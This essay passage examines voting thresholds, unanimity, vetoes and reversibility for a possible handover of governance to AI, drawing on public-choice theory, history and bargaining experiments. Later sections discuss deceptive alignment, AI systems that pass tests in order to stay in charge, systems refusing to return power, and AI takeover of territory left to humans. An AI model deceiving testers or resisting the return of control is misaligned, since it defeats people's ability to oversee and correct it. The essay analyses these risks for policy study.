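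Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision" (1975) develops the point. An arrangement that everyone once accepted can lose most of its support as people's tastes and circumstances change, but under a unanimity rule one person who still likes it can keep it in force without the others' consent. Munger and Vanberg open their article with a remark by Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California, that the status quo is "the only solution that cannot be vetoed".

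Critics of the unanimity rule tend to run together two complaints. One is that the rule treats the options unequally, which is May's point about neutrality. The other is that it treats people unequally, because anyone who prefers the present arrangement can impose it on the rest. The second complaint is more serious because unequal treatment can't hurt an option.

Tullock answered Rae in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. The reply that follows most directly from *The Calculus of Consent* is that the passengers can bargain. The objector could pay the smoker to wait until the next station, or they could agree on an hour with smoking and an hour without. If neither has anything the other would accept, it isn't obvious that a majority vote would make the passengers happier overall.

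This reply can have ugly consequences when the status quo is unjust. Peter Boettke observes in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) that a reformer in Buchanan's tradition has to start from the "here and now" and follow the principle of compensation to its logical conclusion. For example, when Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, parliament gave the slave owners £20 million and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Wicksell avoided this result by requiring a just starting point, a condition that Buchanan dropped.

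Buchanan defended this in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, by denying that a community's constitution can be judged by idealised general standards. He added that people have an economic reason to keep to existing rules, and that this reason depends much less on whether they took part in making them. He returned to the subject near the end of his career in *The Status of the Status Quo* (2004), an article that reviews how to define the status quo, how it emerges and what value it has.

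In a 1975 exchange with the economist Warren Samuels, quoted by Munger and Vanberg, Buchanan said that he could set out his own ideas and imagine God imposing them on everyone, and that most social scientists seemed to spend their time doing this. He asked what entitled him or Samuels to "impose our private values as criteria for social change". Munger and Vanberg put the same challenge to the critics, who need a "measuring stick" for the legitimacy of the status quo that doesn't depend on agreement.

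It's a good challenge to a theorist who has a complete plan for society. It is less convincing in the case of slavery, where nobody needs a complete theory of justice to see that the owners' agreement should not have been necessary. Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, in which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but isn't required. On that reading, abolishing slavery over the owners' objections could be consistent with the theory.

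Whether a veto over a handover is fair depends on whether human self-government is more like slavery or the unlabelled compartment. If it's an ordinary arrangement that some people like and others don't, the critics have shown that a veto favours one side, but not that it is unjust to the other.

The objection raises a different problem for opponents of a handover, because their vetoes protect whatever arrangement is in force when people vote. If a series of small delegations has already put AI systems in charge, then under a unanimity rule one person who likes being governed by them could stop everyone else from taking power back. Opponents could avoid this by requiring unanimity to give up control but only a simple majority to recover it. They would then be openly favouring human rule and would have to defend that on its merits, for instance by arguing that people could still change their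 minds.

### Voters who might exist

Bentham's Bulldog answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that giving AIs more power would reduce total expected disenfranchisement, because he expects almost all future sentient beings to be digital. Under human rule, people might ignore these beings' suffering altogether, which would be far worse than denying them a decisive vote. He thinks the argument works even for someone who doubts that digital minds are possible, because there could be so many of them.

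Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that sentient digital minds will exist, and that there would then be 10,000 of them for each human. Their expected number is a hundred per human, which would give them a large majority, but there is a 99 per cent chance that a handover made for their sake would take power from every human and benefit no digital mind. By the same arithmetic, any imagined population could outvote living people if it were assumed to be large enough.

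The argument therefore holds only if digital minds exist, or are at least likely to, and if they count as members of the group. May's theorem can't settle whether they count. Its anonymity condition requires a group to treat its members' votes alike, but it doesn't define who the members are.

If digital minds exist and count, a unanimity rule would serve them poorly. Even if each of them had a veto under human rule, they could only block rule changes that would worsen their position, while a single human could block any improvement. This complaint is an instance of the status quo objection, and a strong one here. It doesn't by itself justify a handover, because people could correct the injustice without giving up control, either by outlawing cruelty to digital minds or by giving them some share of political power.

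### Thirteen states and one parliament

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, Congress could not tax unless every state agreed to give it that power. In 1781 it asked the states to let it collect a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island, whose economy depended largely on trade, refused in November 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its approval. Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty that would end after 25 years. By 1786 the main obstacle was New York, which earned much of its own revenue from customs duties and would agree only on terms that Congress rejected.

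This example counts against Buchanan and Tullock more than most, because deciding who may tax is a choice of rules. Rhode Island had less than 2 per cent of the population in the 1790 census, so even a rule requiring 90 per cent support by population would have overridden its refusal.

The new Constitution needed ratification by only nine states, and the new Congress passed an import duty within months of first meeting. However, the Constitution took effect only in the states that ratified it. Rhode Island's voters rejected it in 1788, and the state stayed outside the Union until May 1790, when a convention ratified it by 34 votes to 32. That decision wasn't entirely free, because the Senate had just passed a bill to cut off the state's trade. Still, the other states could go ahead without Rhode Island, but handing the whole world to AI could not leave out the people who refused.

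The unanimity requirement had already delayed the Articles. Congress sent them to the states in November 1777, but Maryland held out until early 1781, demanding that other states give up their claims to western land. Virginia agreed to cede much of its claim in January 1781, and Maryland ratified soon afterwards. One could call this blackmail, or one could say that a small state without western land was protecting itself against neighbours who would otherwise have grown much richer and stronger. An outsider often can't tell strategic holding out from a sincere objection, because either way the state refuses until the terms improve.

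In Poland–Lithuania, a single member of parliament could do more damage than a single American state could, because the liberum veto let any deputy end a session and void everything it had passed. A deputy first used the veto in 1652, to stop parliament from extending its session. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Foreign governments bribed deputies to use the veto, and Russia and Prussia worked to preserve it, because a neighbour that could hardly raise taxes or an army was no threat to them. Poland's constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

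The veto was not the only cause. Polish parliaments had sought unanimity for generations before 1652 and had still passed laws, so deputies' restraint in using their power mattered too. The veto also covered everyday business such as taxes, for which Buchanan and Tullock never recommended unanimity, and a single objection cancelled unrelated laws as well. A veto limited to a handover would leave parliaments free to conduct all their other business.

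The bribery is a more relevant warning. Anyone who wanted to stop a handover would need to bribe only one of eight billion people to refuse. A government that expected to lose influence could do this cheaply, and so could an AI company whose product had not been chosen.

Supporters would also have reasons to coerce people who refused. *Majority Rule*, an encyclopedia article, describes how assemblies before the sixteenth century treated unanimity as the ideal and sometimes reached it by shouting dissenters down, wearing them out or threatening them. If one person's refusal were blocking cures for most diseases, she would need protection. A secret ballot would provide it, but it would also prevent supporters from finding out who had refused and what might change her mind.

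### Bargaining in the laboratory

Historical examples don't show how the same people would have behaved under another rule. Miller and Vanberg compared majority rule and unanimity in an experiment with 48 students at Oxford, who divided £20 in groups of three. Half the students needed two votes to pass a proposal, and half needed all three. Each student proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and a computer chose at random which one counted. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again.

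In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals had enough votes under majority rule, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. Part of the difference arises because unanimity requires one more vote, but people also refused more often under it. When offered just enough that a selfish player should in theory accept, 64 per cent refused under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing felt safer under unanimity because nobody could leave the refuser out of the next deal.

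Unanimity delayed agreement but led to a fairer division, which is the trade-off that Buchanan and Tullock described. Under unanimity, 99 per cent of proposers asked for between 31 and 40 per cent of the money for themselves, which left the others close to a third each. Under majority rule, most proposers learned to buy one vote and ignore the other person. In the last ten of the fifteen periods, more than three quarters of proposals gave somebody nothing.

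Buchanan and Tullock also predicted that unanimity would become relatively more costly as groups grew. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, tested that with 101 participants in groups of three or seven. The groups divided £20 or £50, and the money halved after each failure. These are the shares of first-round proposals that passed:

| | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
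|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity rule | 74% | 67% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules, as predicted, but the gap between the rules did not widen, at 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven. People did not generally bargain harder when they had a veto. Among people offered something but less than an equal share, 75 per cent accepted in groups of seven under unanimity, compared with 51 to 57 per cent in the other three conditions. Perhaps nobody wanted to be the only one who spoiled the deal. Proposers caused some of the failures under unanimity by asking on average for 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven.

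Participants in these two experiments couldn't talk to each other. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* reports an experiment in which participants could, but every second of conversation raised the chance that the game would end without a deal. Unanimity led to longer conversations.

But taking longer is sometimes better. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) recounts a 2002 finding by the economists Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo that when the gains from agreement may grow, majorities are prone to agree too early, which can make majority rule less efficient than unanimity. Suppose three people can divide £10 today or £12 tomorrow, and each expects £4 on average if they wait. Under majority rule, one person can offer another £4 today, keep £6 and leave the third with nothing. Those two agree, and the group loses £2. Under unanimity, all three would need at least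 £4 today, which £10 can't cover, so they wait.

A handover could present the same temptation. Even if everyone would do better by waiting for more evidence, a majority might accept an offer now because its members fear that a later coalition will exclude them. With a veto, they could wait without risking exclusion.

### From seven people to eight billion

Experiments with groups of three and seven can show the direction of an effect, such as more delay under unanimity, but not its size in a group a billion times larger. They also leave out what makes a handover hard to agree on. Nobody could end up with less than nothing, so every deal was at least as good as failure for everyone. No student believed that dividing £20 was wrong in principle, as some people may believe about ceding the world to AI.

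The results give a sense of how hard it would be for the whole world to agree. In groups of seven under unanimity, people accepted 91 per cent of the proposals that others made. If six people decided independently at that rate, all six would agree 57 per cent of the time. But 67 per cent of proposals passed, which suggests that people tend to agree on which proposals are good. Eight billion independent voters would have an even chance of all agreeing only if each one's chance of refusing were about one in 11.5 billion. A good proposal would improve those odds, but people also misread ballots. If one voter in a million ticked the wrong box, there would be 8,000 refusals even if everyone wanted the handover.

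Buchanan and Tullock were fairly optimistic about bargaining between rational people. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* they argued that after a failed attempt the possible gains remain and each side may have learned what the other wants, so the parties should eventually agree. They also noticed that a series of small trades leaves less to haggle over each time. Supporters of a handover could therefore propose one limited, reversible step at a time, since someone who holds out over a small step can't demand much for giving way.

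Supporters could also offer everyone the same compensation and promise never to raise it. Holding out would then bring nobody a better offer, so only people who expected to be worse off would refuse. But the promise would be hard to believe, because once everyone but one person had accepted, supporters would badly want to pay that person more. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to be the last to accept.

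A threshold slightly below unanimity removes most of these difficulties. The 99.995 per cent rule from the earlier example allows 400,000 refusals, fifty times the number of mistaken ballots, and anyone trying to buy a defeat would have to bribe hundreds of thousands of voters instead of one. The rule would do little to help a handover that many people sincerely oppose, since one objector in every ten thousand people would still be enough to stop it.

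## Agreeing unanimously on a procedure, then voting on the handover

The procedure most faithful to Buchanan and Tullock's theory has two steps. Everyone first agrees on a rule for deciding about a handover, such as requiring 90 per cent approval, and people later vote under that rule. The losing tenth would then have consented to the risk of losing.

Eight billion people may never agree on such a rule, especially if they already know which side they are on. But smaller groups have come closer on very divisive questions. In 1998, 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland, well short of unanimity, approved the Good Friday Agreement. It allows a simple majority to take Northern Ireland out of the United Kingdom and into a united Ireland, requires at least seven years between votes, and lets people keep British citizenship whatever the result. Many unionists accepted this procedure even though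 they would vote against unification and could lose something they cared about deeply.

### What the rule would have to settle

A threshold is unclear unless people know what it is a percentage of. If only half of the world's adults vote, 90 per cent of the ballots is 45 per cent of adults. The threshold also needs protection from amendment by a smaller majority. If 60 per cent of voters can amend the rule, supporters with 60 per cent can lower the threshold in one vote and approve the handover in a second.

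The rule must also cover emergencies. Rost expects that in a pandemic or a financial collapse people would press an AI system to act beyond its mandate, and would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. A careful rule would make these emergency powers lapse within weeks and would not let anyone treat them as a handover already accepted.

Someone has to enforce a refusal. A no vote would achieve little if companies could still build systems that nobody could stop, or if governments could reach the same result through many small delegations. Enforcement is also the main thing an opponent of a handover would gain by accepting the rule. If she thinks AI systems have a 30 per cent chance of ending up in control without an agreed procedure, mostly through carelessness, she might prefer an enforced procedure that gives a handover a 10 per cent chance.

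Over time, the electorate would also include more people who had never agreed to the rule. If people accepted it in 2030 and voted on a handover in 2060, no voter under 48 would have had a say in the rule. To meet Jefferson's complaint about binding later generations, the rule would have to lapse unless people renewed it.

### Supporters need to win only once

Supporters of a permanent handover need to win only one vote, because they can try again after a defeat and opponents cannot reverse an approval. Suppose that each vote has a 5 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that ten votes all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. A handover becomes more likely than not by the fourteenth vote. To keep the total chance over ten votes at 5 per cent, each vote's chance of passing would have to be about 0.5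 per cent.

Real votes are not independent. If nearly everyone has a settled opinion, ten votes will mostly give the same answer, and the chance that at least one passes stays close to 5 per cent. The 40 per cent figure fits better if opinion swings with events. Supporters could exploit this by calling a vote just after an AI system had cured a disease. In Quebec's independence referendums, the yes side won 40 per cent of the vote in 1980 and 49.4 per cent in 1995. A yes in 1995 would probably have settled the matter, but the no left supporters free to ask for a third vote.

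Longer gaps between votes lower the chance of an eventual yes. If each vote has a 5 per cent chance of passing, annual votes would almost certainly produce a yes within a century, while votes every 25 years would have about a 19 per cent chance of producing one. Requiring two approvals in a row helps more, because the chance of getting them in ten votes is only about 2 per cent. If opinion has changed for good, the second vote will confirm the first, so the requirement mainly stops a handover that depends on a temporary shift in opinion. Denmark's rule that parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice has a similar effect.

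The procedure could instead allow only one vote for all time. One generation could then decide that humans must govern forever, however much the evidence changed. Bentham's Bulldog points out that humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

If a handover lapses every ten years unless people vote to renew it, the advantage shifts from its supporters to its opponents, who need to win only one vote to end it. With a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the handover ends within ten votes. But an expiry date works only if the AI systems give up their power when it arrives.

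### Safeguards in place of votes

People can also make a lower threshold acceptable by limiting what the losers could lose. This is why Buchanan and Tullock recommended general laws, which treat everyone alike. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* they add that, in the extreme case, the right institutions could make the voting rule almost unimportant. If a majority can hardly hurt someone, she has little reason to care how large it is. The citizenship guarantee in Northern Ireland is one such safeguard, since a unionist who loses the vote keeps part of what she wanted to protect.

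A trial period limits losses by limiting how long the arrangement lasts. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The intervening decade is spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping everything reversible. One of the scenario's writers comments in a discussion of it that in practice people should mostly be handing off to AI systems by that point. On that view, the reversible years are a long trial, and the handover that follows might not be reversible.

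Trials are weakest against a system that behaves well in order to gain power. Rost cites research on "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during testing but pursues others once it is in use. Suppose that 5 in 100 candidate systems would abuse power and that a trial exposes four of those five. A system that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being bad, down from 5 per cent, but the remaining bad system is the one that is best at hiding.

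People could also give a minority a right that is weaker than a veto. In the European Union, national parliaments with at least a third of the allocated votes can make the European Commission review a proposed law. This first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike and the Commission withdrew it. As Rost points out, the Commission could have kept the proposal, and it said it withdrew it because governments didn't support it enough. A similar right would protect opponents of a handover better if a third of voters could force a binding vote on taking power back, instead of just a review.

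### How likely a reversal would have to be

The earlier cost formula can show how much a power of reversal is worth. In that example, a person who could lose 10,000 from a collective decision wanted everyone to agree to it. Suppose that people would undo a bad handover with probability *r*, before it did any harm. Her expected loss is then 10,000(1 − *r*), and the share of votes that minimises her total cost is

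*q* = 1.01 − 0.01/√(1 − *r*).

| Chance that people reverse a bad handover | Expected loss | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 100% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 98% |
| 99% | 100 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 69% |
| 99.96% | 4 | 51% |

Even a 90 per cent chance of reversal barely lowers the threshold. A 99 per cent chance lowers it from unanimity to 91 per cent, and a simple majority is enough only if the chance is at least 99.96 per cent. The figures come from an invented formula, but when the possible loss is very large, even a small chance that it cannot be reversed matters a great deal.

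The table assumes that people notice the problem at once. If a bad handover did 1 per cent of its damage before they reversed it, a 99 per cent chance of reversal would leave an expected loss of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199, and the best share would rise to 94 per cent. A simple majority would be too small even if reversal were certain.

It would also be hard to know that the chance was so high. Suppose people test the AI systems by ordering them to give up control, and the systems always comply. It would take about 300 such tests in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the systems would refuse less than 1 per cent of the time, and nearly 7,500 to be as confident that they would refuse less than 0.04 per cent of the time. Even then, an AI system that recognised a test might comply in order to be left in charge.

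The most serious difficulty is that reversal has to work when the handover has gone wrong. Suppose that 98 of every 100 possible AI governments have good values and would all step down if asked, while the other two have bad values and only one of them would. The best voting threshold is then 99.6 per cent, because a bad government would step down only half the time. Using the overall rate, at which 99 in 100 governments would step down, gives a threshold of 91 per cent, which is too low.

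### Whether AI systems would give power back

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, is said to have resolved the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the dictatorship worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. Those conditions did not last. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, although he later resigned, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

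An AI system far more capable than people would meet none of Rost's conditions. He considers several reasons why it might still accept correction. It might sincerely want to, but then people would be relying on the values they hoped to insure against. Engineers might build limits that it could not get around, though nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. It might be too weak to get around them, but then it would lack the abilities that made people want to put it in charge. Rost also allows that a very capable system might work out for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well.

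AI systems might even return power without being asked. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that they might conclude that the handover was a mistake, for example because it lacked broad support. They might finish a limited job, such as removing an immediate danger, and then withdraw. Or they might discover that their own values were flawed and be honest enough to hand back control. The essay considers this likely enough that people should keep their own institutions in place. But in each case the AI systems decide whether to give power back, so an opponent of the handover can only hope that they will.

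People must also be able to govern when they get power back. A reader's comment on the essay warns that institutions can continue to exist formally after their staff have lost the skill to run them. Officials who review an AI system's plans get practice at judging solutions but not at devising them. Their reviews may sound competent for years, so nobody notices the loss. Regular practice without AI would slow the loss, but a successful AI government would make that practice look like a waste of money.

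### Reasons to leave no way back

Being able to reverse the handover also has drawbacks, so there is some merit in the alternative that Forethought raised with Bentham's Bulldog, in which people bind themselves to the decision in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives one reason to make a handover binding. The United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, but neither can trust the other's future leaders. They might trust suitably trained AI systems to enforce the promise. If either government could dismiss those systems whenever it liked, the promise would be no more credible than before.

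A way to reverse the handover could also attract people who want power for themselves. If a committee of twelve could switch off the AI government, someone planning a coup would need to control only those twelve. Voters might also remove an AI government for making the unpopular moral reforms that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for.

The treaty argument supports a narrower commitment than a full handover. Two countries could make AI systems permanent guardians of one agreement while keeping the power to remove them from every other job. The risk of a coup is a reason to let all voters, instead of a committee, decide whether to reverse a handover, and perhaps to require two votes a few months apart.

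The argument about unpopular decisions is harder to accommodate, because it asks people to let AI systems overrule them permanently. Everyone could agree to that in principle, but a binding handover restores the full possible loss, which in the cost example raises the best voting threshold from 91 per cent back to unanimity. Ulysses had only himself tied to the mast, whereas a majority that made the handover irreversible would also bind people who had asked not to be bound.

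### Whether a revocable handover is still a handover

Kokotajlo compares AI rule to a grand vizier running a child king's kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier's mind. Similarly, people who could dismiss their AI systems tomorrow might still have handed over nearly all their decisions. Kokotajlo would no longer call it a handoff if they examined every proposal carefully and often refused.

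People can hand over decisions and keep the ability to take them back, but if their power to remove the AI systems is guaranteed, they have not handed over trust. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine AI systems making all the important decisions under controls good enough to stop the systems from taking over if they tried.

A handover that people could reliably reverse would be close to ordinary policy, and a modest majority might be enough to approve it. But it would lack the permanence that some supporters want. A clause that allows reversal doesn't justify a lower threshold if the handover is permanent in practice.

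A power can also disappear because nobody uses it. The British monarch can legally refuse to approve a bill that parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and one who tried would probably lose the power. If voters went fifty years without overruling their AI government, their power might become ceremonial too. Requiring a renewal vote every few years would help, because voters would then have to use their power.

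### Keeping the solar system

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that humans keep the solar system and leave most of the rest of the universe to AI systems, which limits the handover by place instead of time. He notes that distant resources would take so long to reach that people who care little about the far future would give up little. He accepts that humans might keep making serious moral errors within the solar system, but still thinks the arrangement is worthwhile.

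*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) helps explain why a limit on scope is attractive. It analyses a person's decision whether to delegate to an AI agent, given how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which problems it can reach and solve. To be willing to delegate any decision that might arise, she needs the agent's values to match hers almost perfectly. Under the partition she would keep the decisions that matter most to her, so a mismatch in values might do her less harm.

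However, the partition limits only what AI systems are allowed to decide. An AI civilisation with the resources of a hundred billion stars could still easily take the one it had left to humans. People would keep their local decisions but depend entirely on the AI systems to respect the border. A voter who cared only about the solar system, and thought there was a 99 per cent chance that they would, would want a majority of 91 per cent, just like someone with a 99 per cent chance of reversal.

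Someone who also cares about distant places has less protection. Humans could hardly check whether AI systems were using those places in ways that would horrify them. News from a star a thousand light years away would arrive a thousand years late, and people might never catch up with a ship already on its way. A power to reverse the partition would therefore add little safety. Supporters could propose that AI systems develop one neighbouring star first, though even the nearest is more than four light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take over forty years to get there.

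### "Strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the best-known public call for a decision procedure of this general kind. It would ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in" (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

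Like the two-step procedure, the statement makes "no" the default answer and describes what would have to change. It does not require unanimity to impose or lift the ban, and it sets no threshold. A strong majority could mean 60 per cent or 90 per cent, a difference of 2.4 billion people if everyone in the world voted. The statement also does not specify who would measure support. The institute complains in its announcement that companies lack "broad public consent", but a favourable opinion poll could show buy-in even if nobody had consented to anything.

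The statement's brevity is understandable, since fewer people would probably have signed it if it had included a detailed voting rule. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the statement was meant to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. The statement is also about building superintelligence, not letting it govern. If developers met the condition that superintelligence be controllable, people could keep the power to correct it, and a permanent handover would need a further decision.

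But a government that turned the statement into law would have to add missing details, including how often anyone may test public opinion. If one favourable result is enough to lift the ban, companies can campaign, wait until support rises and commission another poll. People could reimpose the ban afterwards, but only until someone had built a superintelligence that they could not control. To remove the advantage of choosing when to poll, the law could require public support to last through, say, three votes in ten years.
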